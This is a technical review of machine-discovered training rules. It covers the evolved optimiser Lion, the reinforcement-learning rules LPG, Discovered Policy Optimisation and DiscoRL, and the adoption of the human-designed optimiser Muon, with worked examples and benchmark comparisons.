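Chen and colleagues, three of whom had worked on AutoML-Zero, narrowed the search again by supplying the gradient and searching only for an optimiser. The search could still change every part of the optimiser, including how it kept information from earlier steps. Each candidate program received the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables with no fixed use. AdamW also stores two variables, so no candidate could need more memory than AdamW.

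Their rough estimate of the number of possible programs was

$$n_f^{\,l}\; n_v^{\,n_a l}$$

with $n_f$ functions, $n_v$ variables, $n_a$ arguments per line and $l$ lines. For ten lines, 45 functions, five variables and two arguments per line, this is about $3 \times 10^{30}$, without counting the choice of constants. Hardly any of these programs are good. The researchers tested more than two million random ones on a cheap task, and the best was still far worse than AdamW.

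The search therefore started from AdamW. It kept a population of 1,000 programs, which evolved in much the same way as AutoML-Zero's. It could also multiply a constant, such as 0.9, by a random factor to find a better value. Programs could keep lines that had no effect, because a useful change sometimes needs several lines and the search could alter only one at a time. By the end of a search, about 70% of lines had no effect.

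Before training anything, the software traced each program symbolically to identify those that could not run and to produce a fingerprint of the calculation that each valid program performed. If an earlier program had the same fingerprint, the search reused its score. About 89% of programs were repeats, so a search that generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs had to train models with only about a tenth of them.

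Those models were tiny. The vision task used a three-layer transformer and a tenth of ImageNet, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The language task used a two-layer transformer that read 32 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 3,000. As a control, the researchers ran an evolutionary search that could change only AdamW's constants, with four times the compute of the full search. The full search still did much better, so on these tasks the gain came from new formulas rather than tuning alone.

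Programs that scored well on a tiny model could still perform poorly on a larger task. To measure this, the researchers took the best program at each point of a search and tested it on a task about 500 times larger. In one search, performance on the larger task began to fall after 15% of the run, even though scores on the tiny task were still rising. In another, it kept improving until 90% of the run. Performance on the larger task peaked early in half of 50 searches, and the searches where it peaked late tended to produce better optimisers.

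The final choice therefore depended on larger tests. Candidates that did well on the tiny task went on to one ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one 100 times larger. This filters out many rules that work only on small models, but a rule that passes can still fail on models larger than those in the last test.

### From 21 lines to six

The winning program had 21 lines. Software removed the lines that did not affect the result, leaving 12, and Chen and colleagues simplified the rest by hand. They deleted two steps, which clipped the gradient and took its arcsine, after checking that training went just as well without them. They also noticed that three lines calculated a number's sign in a roundabout way, by squaring the number, taking the square root and dividing the original number by the result.

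The remaining complication was the memory of past gradients. With the constants rounded, the program calculated a blend $c$ of the gradient $g$ and the stored value $m$, then used $c$ to calculate the new stored value:

$$c = 0.1\,g + 0.9\,m, \qquad m_{\text{new}} = 1.1\,c - 0.1\,g = 0.01\,g + 0.99\,m$$

The second line of the simplified version of Lion is an ordinary running average with a factor of 0.99, which gives it a memory of about 100 steps. The search had found a constant of 1.109, which the simplified version rounds to 1.1. The unrounded constants give a factor of about 0.998 and a memory of roughly 560 steps. The search therefore produced Lion's structure, but the people who simplified it partly determined its standard setting.

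### One step of Lion

Lion, short for EvoLved Sign Momentum, has three lines:

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

$$m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t$$

Take $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.99$, a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 1, a parameter $\theta = 1$, a stored average $m = 0.10$ and a gradient $g = 0.02$. Then

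$$c = 0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.092$$

$$\theta = 1 - 0.0001 \times (1 + 1 \times 1) = 0.9998$$

$$m = 0.99 \times 0.10 + 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0992$$

Suppose a second parameter differs only in its stored average, $m = 0.001$. Its blend is $c = 0.0029$, about a thirtieth of the first parameter's. The sign of the blend is still +1, so this parameter also moves to 0.9998.

AdamW would move the two parameters by different amounts if their recent gradients had the same typical size. Suppose $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is 0.1 for both. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and negligible bias correction, AdamW's averages would be the same 0.092 and 0.0029, so the fraction in its update would be 0.92 for the first parameter and 0.029 for the second. Weight decay aside, the first would move about 32 times as far. When recent gradients have largely cancelled out, AdamW takes a small step, while Lion still takes a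 full one.

Lion's updates are therefore larger overall, and it needs a lower learning rate. The documentation of Optax, an optimiser library for Google's JAX software, recommends a learning rate 3 to 10 times smaller than AdamW's and a weight decay 3 to 10 times larger. The decay term depends on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, $\eta\lambda$, so the two changes offset each other there.

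The search that produced Lion made a small but useful change to the known idea of using the sign of the gradient. A hand-designed optimiser from 2018, signSGD, has a variant with momentum that differs from Lion mainly in using the same average of gradients to set each step's direction and to carry forward to the next step. In Lion, the current gradient makes up 10% of the blend that sets the direction but only 1% of the stored average. When Chen and colleagues used the same weighting for both, accuracy on a small vision transformer fell from 79.5% to 78.2%, below AdamW's 78.9%.

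### Reported gains

Chen and colleagues compared Lion with AdamW, or with Adafactor where memory was limited, and tuned the learning rate and weight decay for each optimiser. The table shows the results of their main tests.

| Test | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, vision transformer with 87 million parameters | 75.4–75.5% (AdamW) | 77.4% |
| The same model with heavily altered training images | 80.1% (AdamW) | 80.8% |
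| ImageNet accuracy without training on its labels, image-text model BASIC-L | 85.7% (Adafactor) | 88.3% |
| Error score for generated images (lower is better) | 4.7 (AdamW) | 4.1 |
| Average on language tasks after fine-tuning, T5 with 11 billion parameters | 91.1 (AdamW) | 91.6 |
| Average on three text-generation tasks, language model with 7.5 billion parameters | 24.1 (Adafactor) | 24.7 |

The BASIC-L result beat the previous record by two percentage points. On a private Google image dataset, a model trained with Lion matched a model twice its size trained with AdamW and used a third to a fifth of the pretraining compute. In image generation, training with Lion reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps.

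Lion also saves memory because it stores one average per parameter instead of two. A model with 100 billion parameters that needs 1.2 terabytes with Adam would need 0.8 terabytes with Lion. In one example in the paper, Lion could train a vision transformer on 8 chips, while AdamW needed at least 16. Lion's steps were also usually 2% to 15% faster.

Lion's results on language, which matter most for frontier labs, were weaker. On two small text collections, Lion reached AdamW's perplexity 1.5 to 2 times as fast, but each run processed only about 33 billion tokens, and the researchers left out the largest model on one collection because it overfitted severely. They then trained models of 1.1, 2.1 and 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens each, from a dataset of 1.6 trillion. Lion's perplexity matched Adafactor's throughout training. Its average score on the tests that followed was slightly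 higher, but the researchers consider perplexity arguably the more reliable measure.

Much of Lion's advantage probably comes from better generalisation. The vision transformer that gained two points of accuracy had a higher training loss with Lion, 0.75 compared with 0.61. "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" suggests that the sign operation adds noise, which makes the model less likely to memorise its training data. This helps when a model sees the same images 300 times, but much less in language-model pretraining, where most text does not repeat.

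Chen and colleagues list other cases with little or no gain. Lion performed about the same as AdamW on ResNets, an older type of image model, and on a base model for generating images from text. It probably does no better than AdamW with batches of fewer than 64 examples, because the sign of a noisy gradient is often wrong. It does much better with large batches, and beat AdamW by 2.5 points on ImageNet with 32,000 images per batch. Frontier labs also train with large batches, so Lion's weakness with small ones should not be a problem for them.

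### Who has used Lion

Google's advertising model is the only production use named in the paper. Lion was easy to try outside Google, since Optax, TensorFlow and the PyTorch library of the chip maker Cerebras all include it. Inclusion in these libraries is little evidence that anyone trains large models with Lion. In a GitHub discussion in 2023, Xiangning Chen, the paper's lead author, reported that Lion also did better on two large image-text models from the open-source project OpenCLIP, in short runs of 20,000 steps.

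MosaicML used the optimiser Lion to train MPT-7B, an open language model with 6.7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens in 2023. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* says the company chose Lion over AdamW because its updates have a stable size and it halves the memory for optimiser state. The run had no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss that can ruin a training run. MosaicML credited both Lion and a change to the architecture for this, so it is unclear how much Lion helped. In June 2023, the company released a model with 30 billion parameters, also trained on about a trillion tokens. Its model card, MosaicML's *mpt-30b*, lists Lion as the optimiser.

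Databricks bought MosaicML that year and in 2024 released DBRX, a model with 132 billion total parameters, which it presented as a new state of the art among open models. Davis Blalock (2024), who worked at the company, listed "LION optimizer, not Adam" among the model's design choices in a newsletter and wrote that the team had tested almost all of these choices at smaller scale. DBRX shows that a machine-discovered rule can train a large general-purpose model. It was Databricks' flagship and is the largest named language model with documented use of Lion.

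DBRX's use of Lion does not show that Lion was better than AdamW at that size, which would require a second run with AdamW. Databricks reported that its new recipe matched the quality of the MPT models with nearly four times less compute, but those models had also used Lion, so the saving must have come from other changes. The use of Lion for DBRX was also the choice of only one company.

### Why AdamW stayed

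Lion did less well in independent tests on language models than in the original paper. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes an early test from 2023, in which Jean Kaddour and colleagues trained two models, one with 120 million parameters and one with 220 million. Lion and AdamW performed about equally well, except on a few tasks where Lion did poorly. Both models learned by filling in missing words, so the test was only indirect evidence about models that predict the next token.

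In their 2025 comparison of tuned optimisers, Wen and colleagues grouped Lion with others that, like AdamW, treat each parameter separately. None of these optimisers was much faster than AdamW, with an average speedup below 1.2 times. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a comparison that used the same value for both would put one of them at a disadvantage.

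Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed that Lion's performance depends on batch size. On a model with 124 million parameters, it did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens. With 131,000 it beat AdamW in short runs, and with 262,000 it was close behind the two best optimisers. But on a model with 720 million parameters and batches of about a million tokens, two human-designed optimisers, AdEMAMix and MARS, had a clear lead. Pagliardini helped design AdEMAMix, though the benchmark's code is public and the team tuned every method extensively.

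To switch to Lion, a lab with a working AdamW recipe would have to find new values for the learning rate and weight decay, and it would risk an unfamiliar failure in an expensive run. In return, it would save some memory and run each training step slightly faster, with about the same loss, based on results from large datasets. MosaicML thought the switch was worthwhile, but labs that could already fit AdamW's state by spreading it across many chips had less reason to make it.

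By 2025 there were also faster alternatives. Wen and colleagues found that the best optimisers, including Muon, treat each layer's weights as a matrix and transform the whole update with matrix multiplication. Chen and colleagues' search could not have found such a rule because the list of functions they chose in advance did not include matrix multiplication. They acknowledge that the list lacked what advanced second-order methods need. Starting from AdamW further biased the search towards similar rules.

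Lion has nevertheless influenced later work. *Communication Efficient Distributed Training with Distributed Lion* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used Lion's sign-based updates to reduce the traffic between machines, since a sign takes one bit to send instead of the 32 needed for a full-precision number. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes another evolutionary search that found sign-based updates, and calls this convergent evidence for them. This evidence is weak, because the training runs lasted only 500 steps and the resulting rule also kept Adam's adaptive terms.

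*OLion* (2026) combines Lion's sign operation with Muon's orthogonalisation. It converged faster than AdamW, Lion and Muon on models with 124 to 770 million parameters, and its developers also tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model. However, they ran the other optimisers with default settings, and Wen and colleagues had found that tuning the learning rate alone could make a common AdamW baseline twice as fast.

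## Reinforcement learning rules discovered by machine, 2020 to 2025

The search that found Lion was given the gradient as an input, because ordinary training can compute it by comparing the model's output with a correct answer. In reinforcement learning, rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them, so a learning rule must also specify how to compute a gradient from the rewards.

Most human-designed rules start with a value function, a prediction of the total future reward from situation $s$:

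$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent can learn $V$ without waiting for a game to end by using its own prediction for the next situation as part of the target, $r + \gamma V(s')$. This is called bootstrapping. If there is no reward now, the prediction for the next situation is 0.9 and $\gamma = 0.99$, then the target for the current situation is 0.891. The policy then shifts towards actions that turn out better than $V$ predicted.

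A machine search could change what the agent predicts, how it learns those predictions, or how it uses them to update its policy. According to Oh and colleagues, all earlier searches had relied on human-designed value functions and covered only part of the rule.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Their own method from 2020, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), left the meaning of the predictions open. The agent outputs a policy and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers, which mean nothing at first. An LSTM reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards, so its output for each step can depend on what happened later. For every step it receives the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the vectors $y$ for the current and next situations. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ for the policy and a target $\hat y$ for the predictions. The agent's parameters move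 in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - c\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{KL}(y, \hat y)\big]$$

The first term is the basic policy gradient with $\hat\pi$ in place of the advantage. The second pulls $y$ towards its target. KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and $c$ sets the strength of the pull. The LSTM never receives the observations or the list of actions, so the same rule can train agents for very different games.

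Such a rule is hard to discover because a useful prediction doesn't increase reward until the LSTM also starts using it to compute $\hat\pi$. Oh and colleagues trained the LSTM by backpropagating through a window of the agent's updates. Training tended to be unstable unless they penalised large targets and overconfident predictions, and adjusted the agent's learning rate for each environment.

The 15 training environments were simple. In most, an agent moved around a grid collecting objects worth +1 or −1. In the rest, the agent's first action determined a reward that arrived only at the end of the episode. LPG beat A2C, a standard human-designed method, on most of the 15. A variant that used a conventional value function and learned only how to update the policy did much worse than LPG, so learning what to predict was important.

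The predictions came to resemble a value function anyway. Some of the 30 numbers became large near rewarding squares, and these large values spread to neighbouring squares. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as well as from a conventional value function. It could also recover values for lower discount factors than the one used to produce $y$, which a single value estimate couldn't provide.

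LPG then trained agents to superhuman scores on 14 Atari games, although the search had never used a game of that complexity. It still performed worse than A2C overall, and people had to choose its hyperparameters by hand for new environments. Its performance on Atari improved as the researchers added toy environments to the search, and the ones with delayed rewards helped a lot. This suggested that better training environments would produce better rules. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) pursued that idea by adapting the grid worlds during the search, based on how the learned rule compared with a reference algorithm.

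### Discovered Policy Optimisation

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) searched a much smaller space. They kept the human-designed advantage and replaced one function in PPO, a popular human-designed method that limits how far the policy moves in each update. Let $\rho$ be an action's new probability divided by its old one. Once $\rho$ rises above $1+\epsilon$ for a good action, or falls below $1-\epsilon$ for a bad one, PPO gives no incentive to move $\rho$ further in that direction.

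PPO belongs to a family called mirror learning, whose members choose the new policy by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho A - f(\rho, A)\big]$$

over actions sampled from the old policy. The penalty $f$, called the drift function, must never be negative, and both its value and its slope must be zero at $\rho = 1$. As *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) explains, any algorithm that meets these conditions provably improves steadily and reaches the best possible return in the limit. The proof assumes exact maximisation, however, and training a neural network only approximates it with a few gradient steps.

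The drift function was a network with 128 hidden units, designed to always meet the conditions. It started close to PPO's drift function. Evolution strategies then adjusted its weights according to how well a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, could walk after 30 million steps of training. This took two days on four GPUs and about 21,500 training runs. A separate attempt to learn the function from scratch used 350 TPUs for two days and did much worse, although it rediscovered PPO's cut-off for bad actions. A good human-designed starting point mattered a great deal, as it did in the search that found Lion.

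The network trained on Ant beat PPO on most of the other tasks in Brax, the same robot simulator, without any new tuning. Lu and colleagues plotted how it treated different values of $\rho$ and $A$, identified two features that seemed to matter most, and wrote a formula that reproduced them:

$$f(\rho, A) = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}\big((\rho-1)A - \alpha\tanh((\rho-1)A/\alpha)\big) & A \ge 0 \\ \text{ReLU}\big(\log(\rho)A - \beta\tanh(\log(\rho)A/\beta)\big) & A < 0 \end{cases}$$

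with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$. This is Discovered Policy Optimisation.

For a good action with $A = 1$, the incentive to raise its probability fades gradually. Differentiating the objective gives 79% of the full incentive when the probability has doubled and 42% when it has tripled. PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ removes the incentive once the probability has risen by 20%. For a bad action with $A = -1$, the update lowers the probability to about 56% of its old value and pushes it back up if it falls further. The agent therefore keeps trying some actions that look poor, which is useful if the first estimate of them was wrong.

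The formula performed as well as the network and adds only a few lines to existing PPO code. People did much of the work, since they decided which of the network's features to keep. They left out sharp spikes near $\rho = 1$, for example, because including them didn't help. Lu and colleagues also tested the rule on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, as evidence that it works outside robot control. They built everything on Brax's PPO code and warn that the rule may have overfitted to details of that code.

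### DiscoRL's agent and meta-network

Google DeepMind returned to the broader search with far more compute and much harder games. The result was DiscoRL, published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). Like LPG, DiscoRL is a neural network that outputs targets for an agent's policy and predictions.

A DiscoRL agent has five outputs. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* lists them, and *disco-torch*, a community version of the code, gives their sizes.

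| Output | What it contains |
|---|---|
| $\pi(s)$ | The probability of each action |
| $y(s)$ | 600 numbers about the situation, with no meaning set in advance |
| $z(s,a)$ | 600 numbers for every possible action, with no meaning set in advance |
| $q(s,a)$ | The expected future reward after every possible action |
| $p(s,a)$ | A prediction of the policy one step later, for every possible action |

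The last two have fixed meanings, so DiscoRL includes a conventional value function, which LPG lacked. The code in *disco-torch* also estimates values with V-trace and Retrace, two human-designed methods. In *disco-103*, Asystemoffields lists the advantage among the discovered rule's inputs. The search therefore added new predictions to established reinforcement learning machinery.

The rule itself, called the meta-network, has 754,778 parameters. One LSTM reads a short stretch of experience backwards, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and any endings. A second, slower LSTM receives averages from each batch and keeps its state throughout the agent's training. Its output scales the first LSTM's internal values, so the rule can change as training goes on. The meta-network produces targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, and the agent minimises

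$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{x \in \{\pi,\, y,\, z\}} D(\hat x, x)\Big]$$

The sum measures how far the policy and the two open-ended predictions are from their targets. $D$ is a distance between distributions, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ trains the two outputs with fixed meanings. LPG gave a single number for the action the agent took, while DiscoRL gives a target probability for every action.

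### The search for the rule

The meta-network started with random weights, so at first it was a random update rule. A large population of agents played many different games, all using the same meta-network to learn. According to *GREMLIN*, each agent trained for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. The rule therefore had to work for both new and experienced agents.

To improve the meta-network's weights $\eta$, the outer loop estimates the meta-gradient:

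$$\nabla_\eta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta \theta)\,(\nabla_\theta J)\big]$$

$J$ is the reward that agents go on to earn. The factor $\nabla_\theta J$ measures how this reward would change with an agent's parameters, and $\nabla_\eta \theta$ measures how those parameters would have changed if the rule had been slightly different. Computing the second factor requires backpropagation through a window of the agent's recent updates. To save memory, the team recalculated some intermediate results when needed and moved others off the chips.

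The team ran the search twice. The first search used the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark and produced Disco57. The second, which produced Disco103, added ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds, for a total of 103 environments. The table combines the set-up of each search with the results in *[Paper Notes]*. Neither search used the last three benchmarks in the table.

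| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the population | 128 | 206 |
| Compute for discovery | 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours |
| Atari | Interquartile mean of 13.86 | About the same |
| ProcGen | Beat published methods, with no ProcGen games in the search | Higher, with ProcGen in the search |
| Crafter, a survival game | Competitive | Human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Third on a 2021 competition leaderboard | Higher |
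| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Lower than Disco103 | Close to MuZero, DeepMind's planning agent |

### How strong the results are

The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, so a few games with enormous scores can't dominate. Atari scores are normally scaled so that random play is 0 and a human tester is 1, so Disco57's score on a typical game would be about 14 times the human level. No published human-designed rule had scored as high, and Disco57 also needed less time than MuZero.

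These agents were freshly trained, but the search had optimised Disco57 on the same 57 games, so its Atari score is partly a score on its own training set. The ProcGen and NetHack results are better evidence of a general rule, because the search used neither. In NetHack, Disco57 placed third without the hand-made subtasks or extra rewards that people often add for this difficult game. Oh and colleagues also report that the rules worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used in the search.

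"Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms" concludes that discovery improves with the number, variety and difficulty of the environments and with the total amount of experience. Disco103's better scores on ProcGen add little support, since its training set included ProcGen and Disco57's did not. Its gains on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are stronger evidence. But the searches that produced the two rules differed in several ways, and Disco103's used nearly twice as many core-hours, so comparing them can't separate the effect of richer environments from that of more compute. The conclusion does fit the earlier finding that LPG improved with more toy environments.

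The search found its best Atari rule after about 600 million steps per game, or only about three full-length training runs for each game. A research team could easily use more than that to design a rule by hand. But finding Disco103 took about 123,000 core-hours, while the search behind Discovered Policy Optimisation took 192 GPU-hours on older, smaller problems.

### What the predictions encode

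Oh and colleagues found that the new predictions capture upcoming events on moderate time scales. They often spike shortly before a large reward. They also contain information about how random the agent's future choices will be, which an ordinary value function doesn't track. The predictions depend on different parts of the screen from those that most affect the policy and value estimate.

The analysis also showed that the rule uses these predictions. When the researchers altered the predictions for later steps, the targets for earlier steps changed substantially. The search had therefore produced a form of bootstrapping for $y$ and $z$ without anyone writing one.

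This explains some of what the predictions contain, but not what each of the 600 numbers represents or why this mixture trains agents so well. Engineers also have no short formula to use in place of the meta-network. Lu and colleagues could plot their learned function because it depended on only two quantities, whereas DiscoRL's output depends on hundreds of numbers at every step, on the steps that follow, and on the agent's whole training history.

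### Will automated methods lead the design?

Oh and colleagues suggest that the design of such algorithms "may, in the future, be led by automated methods". Disco57 is good evidence that a machine can find a rule that beats human-designed ones on a major benchmark. It is weaker evidence that machines will lead the design, because people still chose the five outputs, the form of the loss, the structure of the meta-network and the games. Improving any of these choices might help as much as a longer search.

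It also doesn't show that this kind of search is the best one. Goldie and colleagues noted in 2025 that different ways of meta-learning reinforcement learning algorithms had been compared very little. By October 2026, *RLDISCOVER* had used language models to rewrite several parts of working reinforcement learning code. It lists LPG and DiscoRL as earlier approaches. If automated methods come to lead, they may resemble this approach more than DiscoRL's trained meta-network.

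Independent tests of Disco103 have been small, with mixed results. *GREMLIN* compared it with DQN, a human-designed method that DeepMind published in 2015. Each score is the average of five agents after four million steps.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
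| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN was ahead on four of the six tasks, including Breakout and Space Invaders, two Atari games that had been used in the search for Disco103. The conditions were very different from those in DeepMind's Atari tests, because the agents were small, read the console's memory instead of the screen, and trained for far fewer than 200 million steps. DQN may not be the better rule in general, but the test shows that Disco103 is not a reliable replacement for a standard method when the agent and training budget change, even on familiar games.

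*GREMLIN* also tested whether the search needs human-designed games. It replaced them with 16 environments made from random neural networks and trained a new rule in about 616 GPU-hours. The new rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games tested, including six designed by people, so training on random environments can improve a rule. But DQN beat the new rule on all six human-designed games. The search used 225 million steps, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57's best rule, so a longer search might close some of the gap.

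Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train agents that had to cooperate with a partner that was also learning. In a short navigation task, the pair's score rose by 1.07 because the partner improved; the Disco103 agent did slightly worse than before when paired with the partner's original version. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. In a cooking game, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 10.0 for Disco103 with unfamiliar partners. The rule can therefore be useful in settings its search never included, but how much depends heavily on the task and the length of training.

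### From games to language models

Developers have shown interest in using DiscoRL for language models, but there seem to be no published results. The developer of *disco-torch* converted Disco103 to PyTorch, the software most people use to train language models, and explains in *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule* that the purpose was to run experiments on language models. The port's only reported test is Catch, a toy game in which the agent learned to catch every falling object within 400 steps.

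The released rule would be difficult to use on a language model without major changes. The agent must output 600 values of $z$ for every possible action and, for $p$, a probability for every pair of actions. These outputs are manageable in a game with 18 actions. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $z$ would have 60 million numbers and $p$ would have 10 billion, at every token. An engineer could shrink or remove these outputs, but the meta-network would then receive inputs unlike any in its training.

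Post-training also starts from a capable model, whereas Disco103 learned to train agents from scratch. VeLO did badly when it took over a partly trained model, and Disco103 could have a similar problem. The reward for a long answer may also arrive thousands of tokens after an important choice. In *disco-torch*, the rule processes fewer than 30 steps at a time, so its predictions would have to carry information about the reward back across many segments.

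Discovered Policy Optimisation would be much easier to try, because it needs only $\rho$ and $A$, which PPO-style training of language models already calculates. Lu and colleagues tested it only on simulated robots and small games, where an agent chooses among far fewer actions than a language model does.

DeepMind released DiscoRL's code and the weights of Disco103 under a permissive licence, so other labs can experiment with them. The code had 370 stars and 26 forks in December 2025, according to the *DiscoRL* page on the listing site Ecosyste.ms. These figures indicate interest among developers, but they aren't evidence that anyone uses the code in large training runs. Another PyTorch version, also called *DiscoRL*, is unfinished.

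Two of DiscoRL's developers, David Silver and Junhyuk Oh, are now at Ineffable Intelligence, a startup valued at $5 billion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The company therefore has the expertise to develop discovered rules further, but that isn't evidence that it uses one to train its models.

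## How the human-designed optimiser Muon spread, 2024 to 2026

Muon, a human-designed optimiser from 2024, has spread much further than Lion or DiscoRL. Several labs have reported using it on models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, making it the best-documented recent case of a new optimiser being adopted for very large training runs. A machine-discovered optimiser would face many of the obstacles that Muon faced. Most of the AI agents that searched for better pretraining optimisers in 2026 started from Muon.

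### Origin in the nanoGPT speedrun

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanoGPT, a short program for training a small version of the language model GPT-2, and challenged others to train the model as simply and efficiently as possible. Keller Jordan and others developed Muon for the resulting speedrun. According to *Muon optimizer*, the page for its software package, Muon improved the record by a factor of 1.35.

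According to the Simons Foundation, the record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.23 minutes in 2026, a speedup of about 37 times. Muon's first entry therefore accounts for only a small part of the total improvement. The gain was still large for a single change of optimiser, but it was measured on a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier lab's.

### How Muon works

A weight matrix in a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. It stretches inputs more in some directions than in others, and the amounts of stretching are the matrix's singular values. The gradient is a matrix of the same shape, with its own singular values. If a few of these are much larger than the rest, an ordinary update changes the layer mainly in the corresponding directions.

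Muon first accumulates gradients with momentum, then evens out the singular values of the result, and then moves the weights:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad O_t \approx UV^\top \ \text{ where } \ M_t = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\, O_t$$

Here $W_t$ is the weight matrix, $G_t$ its gradient and $M_t$ the accumulated gradients. $\Sigma$ contains the singular values of $M_t$, and $U$ and $V$ contain the directions. Orthogonalising the update means leaving out $\Sigma$, which keeps the directions and sets every singular value to 1.

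Computing $U$ and $V$ exactly is slow on a GPU, so Muon uses an approximation, the Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides $M_t$ by the square root of the sum of its squared entries to get $X_0$, and then repeats

$$X_{k+1} = aX_k + b\,(X_kX_k^\top)X_k + c\,(X_kX_k^\top)^2X_k$$

This method needs only matrix multiplication and addition, which GPUs do quickly. Each round leaves the singular vectors unchanged and turns every singular value $x$ into $ax + bx^3 + cx^5$. Jordan's version uses $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$, usually for five rounds.

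Suppose the accumulated gradients have singular values of 10 and 0.1. The square root of the sum of their squares is almost exactly 10, so dividing by it gives about 1 and 0.01. The five rounds then change these values as follows.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger value | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Smaller value | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.70 |

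Plain momentum would change the layer 100 times as much in the first direction as in the second, while Muon changes it about equally in both. Neither value ends at exactly 1, because Jordan's coefficients sacrifice precision to raise small values quickly. AdamW can't equalise the directions because it rescales each parameter's update separately, regardless of the parameter's position in the matrix.

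Muon applies only to the weight matrices of hidden layers. In DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs, Adam still handles the embeddings, layer norms, biases and output layer, according to PyTorch. A model "trained with Muon" is therefore partly trained with Adam or AdamW.

### Moonshot's changes for larger models

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, published the first detailed study of Muon at larger scale in February 2025, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025). The study found that Muon's advantage shrank with larger models and more training data. The weights and layer outputs kept growing, beyond the range that the 16-bit number format represents precisely.

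Adding AdamW's weight decay solved this. On a model with 800 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon without weight decay learned faster at first, but the version with weight decay finished with a lower loss than both the original Muon and AdamW. Such a problem could easily go unnoticed in a speedrun that lasts a few minutes.

The size of Muon's updates also depended on the shape of the matrix. In an orthogonalised update, the typical size of an entry is $\sqrt{1/\max(A,B)}$ for a matrix with $A$ rows and $B$ columns. That is about 0.031 if the longer side is 1,024 and 0.008 if it is 16,384, so large matrices learned too slowly and small ones could become unstable. Moonshot's version rescales the update:

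$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\big(0.2\sqrt{\max(A,B)}\; O_t + \lambda W_{t-1}\big)$$

With Moonshot's scaling, the typical entry in Muon's update matrix is 0.2 for every matrix shape, similar to AdamW's. This made Muon easier to adopt, because a lab could keep the learning rate and weight decay it had tuned for AdamW. PyTorch now includes Muon and offers both Jordan's scaling and Moonshot's.

To estimate the speedup, Liu and colleagues trained models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters with each optimiser, after a grid search for AdamW's best settings. Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss, a speedup of about 1.9. They fitted the following curves, where $C$ is compute:

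$$L_{\text{Muon}} = 2.506\,C^{-0.052}, \qquad L_{\text{AdamW}} = 2.608\,C^{-0.054}$$

AdamW's loss falls slightly faster than Muon's as compute rises. The curves imply that Muon's speedup shrinks by about 8% with every tenfold increase in compute, but their exponents are rounded too coarsely for this figure to be reliable.

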